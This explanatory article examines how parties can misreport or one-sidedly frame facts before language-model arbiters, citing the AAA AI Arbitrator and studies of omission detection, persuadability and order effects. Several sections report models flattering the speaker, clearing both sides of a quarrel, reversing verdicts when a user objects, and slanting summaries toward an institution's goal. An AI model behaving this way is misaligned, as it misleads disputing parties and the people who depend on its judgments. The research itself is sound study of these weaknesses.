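# Strategic misreporting and one-sided framing of facts before language-model arbiters

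## What does an AI arbiter decide from, and how can a party slant it?

An AI arbiter is a program, today nearly always a language model, that weighs the accounts of people in a dispute and states a conclusion. The conclusion may be binding, like an arbitrator's award, or it may be only a proposed settlement that either side can refuse. An arbiter limited to such proposals is a mediator. The parties are the people or organisations with a stake in the outcome who submit the accounts. Each gains from a favourable conclusion, so each has a reason to present the facts in its own favour. Strategic misreporting means giving the arbiter an account that differs from what one believes, through a false statement, an exaggeration or a misleading omission. One-sided framing is subtler, because the wording can favour a party even when every sentence is true. Judges and human arbitrators have always faced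 both. Forged documents, and instructions to the machine hidden inside a submission, are a separate problem.

### What the model has before it

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When someone asks it to settle a dispute, it writes the reasons and the verdict as it writes anything else, one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text in front of it.

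An AI arbiter reads an instruction from the operator and submissions from the parties. In the instruction, the operator tells the model to decide the claim under given rules, give reasons and state a sum. The model also draws on its training, which supplies general knowledge of contract law and building prices, along with habits about what a believable complaint sounds like. The training contains nothing about the particular dispute, so the model has no information about the work or the conversation if both sides leave it out. Some operators let the model use a search tool or question the parties, but this helps only if the missing fact left a trace or someone is willing to disclose it.

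Parties can now give an AI arbiter much more material than they could a few years ago. In 2022 a user of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could put in a couple of sentences and get a few back, as the commercial mediator Greig recalls in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready* (2025). By May 2025 a user could upload hundreds of pages. More pages give the model more to reason from, but the parties still choose them, and so decide much of what the arbiter will know. A human who decides on documents alone has the same problem, but human arbitrators often hold hearings, where they can watch a witness respond to an awkward question.

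### Where models draft, recommend or decide

The best-documented service is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that it was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards. The AAA's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, also lists commercial cases. Both parties must opt in. As of July 2026, the platform took only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California, according to the AAA's *Release Notes*.

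Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays 2,500 dollars and files a statement with evidence and legal authority. The respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant then has another ten to reply. The model summarises each side's material, and the parties may comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the rules call a "preliminary decision". A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the result. The parties never see the draft or the model's analysis of the key issues. They can agree at the outset that the award will be advisory only.

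The human signature protects the parties against only some errors. Under the same rules, the model and the human arbitrator both "only consider the position, argument, and evidence included in a party's submission(s)", so the human can correct a misreading of the file but cannot check the file against the building site. The comment stage has the same limit, because a party can point out that the model garbled its account, but a slanted account that the model summarised faithfully goes uncorrected. If the respondent files nothing, the case still goes ahead, and the arbiter has only one account to work from.

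The human arbitrator may also not check the AI's work carefully. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators could gradually come to approve drafts instead of judging cases. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

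As of March 2026 the tool had not issued its first award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's bulletin *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The Association nonetheless cites "early results" of at least 35 percent savings in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, though Gorer calls the cost figure an early estimate. In mid-2026 the National Law Review reported that the ceiling for construction claims was $25,000 and that disputes between insurers and healthcare providers were the next planned area. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question about complex or subjective cases.

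In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a companion to its AI Arbitrator, the Resolution Simulator for construction disputes. It applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a non-binding simulated decision. Its stated purpose is to help a party assess its case, but a party could just as easily use it to test whether leaving out an awkward fact would help. It could run its account with and without the fact, compare the two decisions, and file the version that did better.

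Other companies want to remove the human arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, present Arbitrus.ai, a commercial service in which a machine conducts the whole arbitration for a flat $10,000, compared with a usual cost they put at $100,000. They ran it on 100 hypothetical cases and found no hallucinations (material that a model makes up), no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the text. They conclude that it performs as well as human arbitrators. Two of the three run the company that sells it. A larger problem is that hypothetical cases have no real events to check against, so a grader can tell whether the opinion is well sourced but not whether the arbiter believed the wrong party.

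### One kitchen, five kinds of slant

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to fit a kitchen. Some of the work is bad and would cost $2,500 to fix, but the owner claims $4,000. The written contract covers the price and the layout, but the two agreed on several other points aloud, and only they know what they agreed. A documents-only service could take on this kind of dispute, although the Association's filing fee would equal the cost of the repair.

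The owner can slant the account in at least five ways. The table gives an example sentence for each and what the owner knows. A fact-checker here means any person or machine that compares single statements with outside sources.

| Kind of slant | Sentence in the owner's account | What the owner knows | Could a fact-checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "I never agreed to a laminate worktop." | The owner did agree, aloud, in return for a lower price. | Not here, since no record exists. Yes, where a document contradicts the statement. |
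| Exaggeration | "Repairing the defects will cost 4,000." | The repair costs 2,500. | Yes, with an independent quote. |
| Selective disclosure | "The builder finished three weeks late." | True, but halfway through the owner asked the builder to move the sink. | No. The sentence is true, and the trouble lies in what is missing. |
| Equivalence framing | "Six of the twenty cupboard doors do not close properly." | True, and so is "Fourteen of the twenty doors close properly." | No. Both sentences state the same fact. |
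| Unearned certainty | "The damp under the sink definitely comes from the builder's pipes." | The owner suspects the pipes, but nobody has looked. | In part. A plumber can find the cause, but not how sure the owner was. |

Selective disclosure means reporting only true facts while leaving out those that hurt one's case. Equivalence framing means restating a fact in logically equivalent words that favour a different conclusion. Unearned certainty usually comes from leaving out a hedge, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty. An honest owner would have written "I think the damp comes from the pipes", but without "I think", the owner's suspicion reads like a finding.

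Not all of this is dishonest. The owner who counts the six bad doors believes every word, and so does an owner who is wrongly sure about the pipes. Neither is misreporting, because both say what they believe. A rule against lying wouldn't prohibit either account, yet either might change the verdict.

The kinds also overlap, which a careful party can exploit. Suppose the owner collects four quotes for the repair, three near 2,500 and one of 4,000, and submits only the highest. A genuine document now supports the figure of 4,000. The exaggeration, which an independent quote would have exposed, has become a selective disclosure. A fact-checker who examines the document will find nothing wrong, so someone has to ask whether there were other quotes. Fact-checking alone may therefore push skilled parties away from false claims and towards true but misleading ones.

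The builder can slant an account in the same ways, by writing that fourteen doors close properly, that the owner never complained during the work, and that the damp is certainly condensation. Game theorists call a procedure incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting when the others report truthfully. Comparing two written accounts has no obvious feature that would ensure this.

### Which errors can anyone count?

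Nobody can say that slanting leads an arbiter into error unless they know the right answer, and in some disputes nobody does.

Some questions have a checkable answer. The fair price of a repair is roughly one of them, since independent tradespeople can inspect the kitchen and give a quote. Many disputes on prediction markets, where people bet on public events, are also checkable, because an outsider can look up what happened and mark a decision right or wrong. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events on one such market, Polymarket, at about $972 million. They tested whether models with web access could match the decisions of UMA, the voting system that settles those disputes.

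Other questions have an answer that only the parties know. For example, a researcher reading the file afterwards can't find out whether the owner agreed to the laminate worktop. A researcher can invent a dispute and decide what the parties said to each other, which gives a correct answer to compare with the verdict. But if the file contains no evidence of that answer, a wrong verdict shows only that the file was uninformative.

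On some questions, competent arbitrators can disagree without either being mistaken, even when no facts are in dispute. One might consider a door that closes only with a push a defect, while another might consider it ordinary wear in a new kitchen. They might also disagree about how much the builder should lose for a scratch that nobody notices.

Researchers can directly measure an arbiter's error, the gap between its verdict and the truth, only on questions with checkable answers. For other questions, they usually measure the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which a change of presentation changes the verdict, because they can do so without knowing who should have won. They submit each case to the arbiter, rewrite the submission without changing the underlying events, submit it again and count how often the winner changes.

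A flip rate still sets a minimum for the error rate when a dispute has two possible verdicts and one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. When the verdict flips between two versions of the same case, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If a share *f* of cases flips, the error rate averaged over both versions must therefore be at least *f*/2. For example, a flip rate of 20 percent means an average error rate of at least 10 percent. A low flip rate does not guarantee a low error rate, because an arbiter that always sides with the builder never flips and may be wrong half the time. This minimum does not apply where competent judges differ on the verdict, but a flip is still a defect in those cases because the outcome depended on wording that gave no reason for it.

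What a flip means also depends on the kind of slant. Equivalence framing leaves the information in the file unchanged, so an arbiter that flips has reacted only to the wording. Selective disclosure changes the information, so the arbiter may be reasoning properly from what it has when it flips. For example, it may blame the builder for the delay because the owner left out the request to move the sink. The flip then measures how much the omission helped the owner, and it would be unfair to count it as a reasoning error.

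Any such figure needs a baseline, because verdicts also change when the file stays the same. In one test on real disputes, they varied with the model used. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, a service that draws jurors at random from an online community. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to language models, with the same decision rules the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human result.

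The team then ran the same 99 files through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which reached a different verdict from its predecessor on 11. Ten of those verdicts moved from the consumer to the platform and one moved the other way, which raised the platform's share of wins from 86 to 95 percent. The shift was probably systematic, because chance variation between runs would push verdicts in both directions about equally, and eleven coin tosses produce a split of ten to one or worse only about once in 85 tries. This is not strictly a flip rate, since the team changed the arbiter rather than the presentation, but it is a useful comparison for flip rates because it shows that an ordinary software update altered one verdict in nine.

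One of the eleven cases shows how the versions differed. A customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication record linking the charge to the customer. The older version found strong initial evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer one agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim from the documents in the file. Competent lawyers disagree about where to place that burden, and the test cannot establish which version was right. The choice still matters for slanting, because a stricter arbiter lets the party without the burden of proof stay silent at little risk.

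Kleros has a commercial interest in the article's recommendation to use panels of several models, because its business is deciding disputes by panel. That is a reason for caution about the remedy more than about the counts. The team also notes that a company that knows which model version favours it has a strong incentive to name that version in its contracts, improving its odds before either side submits anything.

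## What happens when the arbiter hears one side or an incomplete record?

Suppose the kitchen owner files a claim about the three-week delay but leaves out the request to move the sink, and the builder never answers. The owner's account is as fluent as a complete one, and nothing in it shows that a fact is missing. The model will tend to answer from this account unless something prompts it to consider what else happened.

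Models are poor at detecting omissions even when asked to look for them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can identify text that has been removed from a document. They performed badly, and worse when less was missing, but improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder at each gap. The researchers think the cause is attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each word to the words before it, because a model can't relate anything to a word that isn't there.

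*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports the same difficulty in models that check AI-written medical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2 percent of suspected wrong doses and 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions. Some of the suspected omissions may not have been real, but omissions are also harder to verify because the checker has no text in the note to quote, as it does for a wrong dose. Placeholders marking the missing text can't help an arbiter, because anyone who could put them in the right places would already know what the party had left out.

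### Thirty disputed questions, argued from one side

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) is the most direct test of one-sided argument. It used 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether an event or institution was good for a country. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one view, 132 in all. Every argument was one plain sentence, checked by hand for falsehoods. Five models answered each question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without, and the majority answer counted as the model's position.

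The table gives the results when the arguments appeared as one block of text and the model answered yes or no. "Yes" means the model agreed with the view the arguments supported. The remaining answers were neutral, including refusals and answers that gave both views.

| Model | "Yes" without arguments | "Yes" with arguments | "No" without arguments | "No" with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 60% | 30% | 17% |
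| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% | 90% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 40% | 77% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 43% | 77% | 57% |

The prompt format changed the size of the effect. In one variant, the prompt showed a conversation in which the model had already agreed with each argument, then asked whether it agreed or disagreed with the view, and agreement by gpt-oss-120b rose from 3 to 57 percent. But when the question invited a yes or no confirmation ("This is something bad. Right?"), the models stayed neutral on almost everything. Three arguments could work as well as seven. Across the study, most answers that started out negative or neutral did not become positive.

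These percentages are coarse, because one question out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The 50 repetitions also add less information than they seem to, because Cisneros-Velarde ran the models at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable next word and so gives nearly the same answer each time. All five models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none of the questions was about who did what to whom.

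In a control experiment, Cisneros-Velarde tested whether the models would answer "yes" regardless of the arguments' content by replacing each question's arguments with those from a different question. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of "yes" answers in the block format fell from 43 to 7 percent, slightly below the share with no arguments. A general tendency to answer "yes" would have persisted with the mismatched arguments, so the content of the arguments mattered.

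The control doesn't fully rule out agreeableness, though. Relevant arguments also show which answer the asker favours, while irrelevant ones hide it. A model that favours whichever answer the asker seems to prefer would therefore produce the same pattern as a model persuaded by the reasons. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding who submitted the arguments might reduce agreeableness but would not reduce the effect of the reasons.

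### Both sides of the same quarrel

Another way to separate the two is to let each side of the same conflict tell its own story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters not at fault. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The researchers gave both versions to 11 models in separate conversations and allowed only a verdict for or against the narrator.

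On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 percent, GPT-5 in 22 percent and Llama-8B in 68 percent. If the homeowner and the builder each described their quarrel to one of the weaker models, it could easily rule in favour of both.

Flattery of the user is probably not the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, which removed the first-person narrator a model might flatter. The rate for GPT-4o fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and the rate for Llama-70B rose by one point. The selection of facts in each story may explain much of the result.

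An audit of the rewritten stories supports that reading. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52 percent of them had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the rewriting removed the detail that put the narrator in the wrong, a model could reasonably clear both narrators because it was judging two different records. The 48 percent therefore mixes favouritism towards the speaker with the effect of selective disclosure, and an arbiter that hears only one person is exposed to both.

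In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the same pairs, so the rewriting problem also affects their figures. They compared the programming interface (API), which developers use to build services, with the consumer apps that most people use.

| Model | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, consumer app |
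|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four apps were about twice as likely as the API to tell both sides they were right. The study could not determine why. A company that builds an arbitration service would normally use the API, while a party who wants an opinion before filing will probably open the app.

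That advice can make a dispute harder to resolve before any arbiter sees it. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict with a model that either affirmed them or did not. Those who talked to the affirming model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The effect also appeared when 800 people had live conversations about conflicts from their own lives. This is a particular problem for mediators, because either party can refuse their proposals.

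The role an operator assigns to the model also affects how often it agrees with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model playing a casual friend agreed 93 percent of the time on topics where it was prone to do so. Agreement dropped to 5 percent with no assigned role and 2 percent when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. An instruction to act as an impartial arbiter might lower the rates for personal quarrels too, but none of these studies tested such an instruction.

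### True documents, wrong answers

Unlike personal quarrels, the questions in other experiments have known correct answers, so researchers can count how often a true but unsuitable record leads to a wrong conclusion.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and gave models true statements about the wrong year, place or person. For example, they might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 but supply the correct wage for 1 January 2016. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without any text, these true but inapplicable statements moved six open-weight models to the wrong answer in 29.3 percent of cases. False statements about the right year did so in 75.4 percent.

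In the kitchen dispute, the equivalent would be a genuine repair quote for a larger kitchen. The effect could well be stronger there, because the models in the experiment could give the right answer beforehand, and an arbiter could not.

Adding the correct fact almost removed the harm from the true but inapplicable statement, which then misled the models in 0.9 percent of cases. This favours hearing both sides, provided that the other side has the missing fact and submits it. Adding the correct fact helped much less against the false statement, which still misled the models in 21 percent of cases. The rate was 38.1 percent when the false statement came first and 3.9 percent when it came second, so the order in which an operator pastes the parties' submissions into the prompt may matter.

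The models often missed the mismatch, even though the text explicitly gave its year or place. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a statement applied to the question, the models identified only 62.4 percent of the inapplicable ones. On questions where a model had classified the statement as inapplicable, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3 percent of the time when given only that statement.

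A party can also exploit the absence of evidence. Suppose the builder claims that the owner never complained during the work, and attaches twelve text messages, none of which contains a complaint. The arbiter can't tell from the messages alone whether they are the entire correspondence or whether the builder picked them from two hundred. They are good evidence that the owner didn't complain by text in the first case, but show almost nothing in the second.

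Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 2,500 pairs of records based on this distinction. The records in each pair contained the same facts and came with the same question, such as whether a conference had published any paper with a certain phrase in its title. The right answer was "no" for the record that covered everything the question asked about, and "unknown" for the other, which was partial or complete only for something narrower.

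Without special instructions, the models often answered "no" from a record that could not support that answer. Qwen3.5-9B did so 37 percent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41 percent, and Gemma-4-12B 76 percent. They did worst when only the type of source implied that the record was partial, as with a page of search results. On those records, the three models correctly answered "unknown" in 25, 13 and 0 percent of cases, respectively.

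Explaining the rule to the models helped, but making them more cautious increased other errors. When Min and colleagues added an instruction to default to "unknown", Qwen's unsupported "no" answers fell from 27 to 13 percent, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13 to 31 percent. They also asked each model to state what the question covered, what the record covered and whether the record was sufficient. The first mistake was most often in the description of the record, so the models often misjudged what the record covered before drawing any conclusion from it. These models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

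Developers of fact-checking systems have run into the same problem. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, includes a hard rule that a claim is never refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without the rule, a model tends to confuse "the evidence does not mention this" with "the evidence contradicts this". Legal tribunals, by contrast, sometimes draw an adverse inference, concluding that what a party withheld would have hurt its case, but they first have to notice that something is missing.

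### When a model drafts the account

A party may also ask a language model to write its submission, and the model might leave out unfavourable facts without being told to. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested something close to this in *JANUS*. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution informs someone making a decision, such as a university writing to a prospective student. Each scenario had three true facts in favour of the decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The instructions did not tell them to hide or soften anything.

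The models kept almost all the unfavourable facts. The selection score was the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones, so omitting one unfavourable fact would raise it by about 0.33. The largest average increase for any model was 0.03, equivalent to about one extra omission in every ten or eleven summaries.

The wording changed much more. A judge model scored the wording of each stated fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30 when the summarising model had a goal. For instance, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Favourable facts also tended to move ahead of unfavourable ones. The version of DeepSeek v4 that reasons at length before answering slanted its summaries more than the ordinary version, but extended reasoning had no consistent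 effect across the Qwen models.

The result suggests that, in the kitchen dispute, a model given the whole story would mention the owner's request to move the sink, but late in the statement and in gentle words. The arbiter would still be better informed than if the statement omitted the request. That benefit is lost if the owner never tells the drafting model about the sink, or tells it to leave the sink out. Giannouris and colleagues also supplied only six facts, which fit easily into a short summary. A model summarizing two hundred pages would have to leave something out, and the experiment does not establish what it would omit.

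### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

The arbiter's own earlier decisions can also bias the record. Operators often run many items through one conversation because it is cheaper, so the model reads its earlier verdicts along with each new case. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied this effect with 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether online comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90 percent "yes", 90 percent "no" or evenly split.

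The earlier judgments concerned other items, so they were not evidence about the new one. They still moved the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average and changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3 percent of comparisons. In code review, the most debatable of the three tasks, the most common verdict changed in 29.3 percent of comparisons. The standardised effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model's answers had varied without earlier judgments in the conversation as for items on which it had always given the same answer. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty.

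The direction of the shift is less certain than its existence. Temkit interprets the results as showing that models lean towards the prevailing verdict, more strongly after a run of "no", and drift towards "no" even after a balanced history. But under the formula printed in the paper, the score reported after mostly negative histories would mean fewer "no" answers. In a follow-up on code review with two small models, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. The size of the effect also depends on how one treats the 7 percent of replies without a clear yes or no, and it nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption.

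Even so, a fair hearing matters most for the uncertain items. An arbiter that has just rejected five of the owner's complaints about the kitchen may judge the sixth, a borderline scratch, differently than if it had seen only the scratch. A party might try to exploit this by choosing the order of its claims, though nobody seems to have tested that. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item. That is easy for unrelated cases but harder for several claims in one dispute, because they share facts.

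### Is following the record a fault?

Users often want a model to answer only from the material they give it. A shop that gives a model its new refund policy wants an answer based on that policy, not on an older version the model saw in training. Similarly, in an arbitration confined to the submissions, a builder could fairly object to losing because the arbiter assumed the existence of a message that nobody filed.

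Asking for more information also has drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model would be worse to use if it asked for clarification or evidence in every case, and they leave open when it should ask. Wang and colleagues tried another form of caution, telling models to use only text that applied to the question and otherwise to decline. The share of answers that followed the inapplicable text roughly halved, but mainly because the models declined far more often, which in arbitration would leave the dispute unsettled. Accuracy also fell, even when the models had been given the correct fact.

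This is a good reason to decide from the file, but a weaker reason to assume the file is complete. An arbiter can find that the twelve messages contain no complaint without finding that the owner never complained. If the owner had to prove a complaint, both findings may lead to the same award. But the first leaves the builder's selection open to challenge and lets the human who signs the award see which document to ask for. The experiments on partial records gave the models a fixed set of answers, so a model could choose "unknown" but could not request the other 188 messages from the builder.

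## When both sides are heard, how often does the better advocate win?

Once the builder answers the claim, the arbiter no longer depends on the owner's choice of facts. But it has to choose between two arguments, and one side may argue better. People pay for good lawyers because they expect skilled argument to affect the result. If skilled argument also affects language models' decisions, a party can gain an advantage without slanting any facts.

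Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much advantage the better advocate has. In each trial, two language models argued opposite sides of a legal dispute and a third judged who should win. The judge received the same statement of facts whichever models were arguing, so the experiment measures the effect of advocacy, not of lying or leaving facts out.

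### Fifteen cases that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They took five each from the US federal Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

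GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They were told to make the strongest argument they could in at most 300 words while staying honest and faithful to the facts. In one condition they saw only the facts and the central legal question. In the other they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each model wrote five arguments for each side of each case in each condition, for a total of 1,200.

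The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, some of them the same model allowed more or less reasoning before answering. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis picked a case at random and drew one argument for each side, always from different advocates. The judge read the facts and both arguments, reasoned step by step and named a winner. Each configuration judged 1,200 trials, and 35 of the 24,000 total trials ended without a clear winner.

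The random draw makes the comparison fair, since each advocate argued the stronger and the weaker side of a case about equally often. An advocate that kept winning must therefore have won because of its arguments.

### From wins to a score

Persuadability is how far a judge model's decisions depend on which advocate argued the case, whatever its merits. Suppose two advocates meet in *n* trials, and one wins *m*₁ of them and the other *m*₂. The judge's pairwise persuadability for those two advocates is

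*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is the difference, 50, divided by 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the two win equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Suttle and Lillis also average the score over all six pairings of the four advocates and call the result population persuadability.

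Replacing the weaker advocate with the stronger one raises a party's average chance of winning by twice the persuadability score. At a score of 0.25, a party wins on average 75 percent of the time with the stronger advocate and 25 percent with the weaker one, a difference of 50 points, so at least half of the verdicts must change when the advocates swap sides. When a question has one right answer, the error rate is at least half the flip rate. The persuadability score is therefore a minimum error rate on such questions, though not on these 15 appeals.

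A score slightly above zero means little, because a judge that picked winners at random would score about 0.04 on average. Each pair of advocates met in roughly 100 trials per condition, and random picks would rarely split those trials exactly evenly. The score doesn't depend on which advocate came out ahead, so any uneven split gives a score above zero.

All 20 judges scored well above that. Population persuadability ranged from 0.080 to 0.201, so the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge (Suttle and Lillis put the upper figure at 71). In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 percent of the time and 91 percent, the rate for DeepSeek's chat model.

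The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, and GPT-4o, the least. Claude and Gemini were nearly evenly matched. "Stronger" here means only that an advocate won more often, because the score doesn't separately measure the quality of its arguments. Given the large number of trials, the results for these 15 disputes are very unlikely to be due to luck, but another 15 disputes might give different figures.

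### Firm judges and confused ones

A low score could mean that a judge studied the case and held to its own view. But a judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would also score low, because neither advocate could gain an advantage. An arbitration service would want only the first kind of judge.

To separate them, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials. They asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the opposite result. The judge saw this argument either in a fresh prompt or after its own earlier verdict, as a user's reply. A judge should mostly keep a considered view, but it may follow the only argument it has if it can't evaluate arguments.

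The table compares eight of the judges. The win rates come from the two-sided trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | Two sides: stronger advocate's average win rate | One side, fresh prompt: verdict changed | One side, after its own verdict: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 11% |
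| Gemini 3 Pro, longer reasoning (3.1 Pro in the one-sided trials) | 61% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek chat | 69% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 75% | 90% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% |

With two advocates, GPT-5-nano seemed to hold its verdicts as firmly as Claude Sonnet. With only one advocate and a fresh prompt, it changed its verdict 82 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Claude. Some of those changes were ordinary inconsistency, since GPT-5-nano gave its usual verdict only 72 percent of the time without arguments. But that much inconsistency would make two identical runs disagree at most about 40 percent of the time, so the argument must have changed many of the verdicts.

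A second check supports this. A judge that forms a view of each case should favour one party, regardless of who is arguing, more often than a judge that answers partly at random. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Claude Sonnet had a significant preference of this kind in 13 of the 15 cases, and GPT-5-nano had one in eight. GPT-5-nano's count fell to six when the advocates had also seen the original arguments. The small Qwen3-8B models don't fit the pattern as neatly. They scored lower than the larger models in the same family but had clear preferences in most cases, so they may have been less persuadable because they had formed views of the cases, rather than because they answered at random.

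Bigger models were therefore much firmer in one-sided trials but only somewhat firmer in two-sided ones. More reasoning lowered the score in most comparisons among the large commercial models and often raised it among the small ones, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis suggest that reasoning can make a weak judge more persuadable because it must understand both arguments before it can prefer the better one.

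All four Claude configurations were 31 to 59 percentage points more likely to change their decisions when the argument came as a reply to a verdict they had already given. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to do so. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. A service that showed the loser a draft award and invited a response would recreate this situation. The American Arbitration Association's rules avoid it by keeping the draft from the parties.

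### Who goes first

Suttle and Lillis also reran every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The order was legally irrelevant, but the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 11 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge to 58 percent when the judge was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

Part of this is noise. An earlier paper, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), tested models on 500 split appeals, asking each model about each appeal 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the same arguments differently.

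Suttle and Lillis compare each judge's reversal rate with how often it departed from its usual verdict when it saw no arguments. This understates the noise, because two runs can disagree when either one departs from the usual verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro with longer reasoning gave its usual verdict 92 percent of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to 15 percent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than its reversal rate of 11 percent. By this stricter comparison, noise alone could explain the reversals of five of the 20 judges. Claude Sonnet with longer reasoning changed 18 percent of its verdicts, but noise alone would change at most 6 percent.

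The printed significance tests show that two judges consistently favoured the party presented first and five favoured the party presented second. Suttle and Lillis count an eighth judge, a Gemini model, but their test for it shows no significant lean. Mistral Small leaned the most, choosing the first party only 35 percent of the time. A judge can also be unstable without favouring either position. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first party in 51 percent of trials, but reversing the order changed 58 percent of its verdicts, compared with about half if it had chosen at random.

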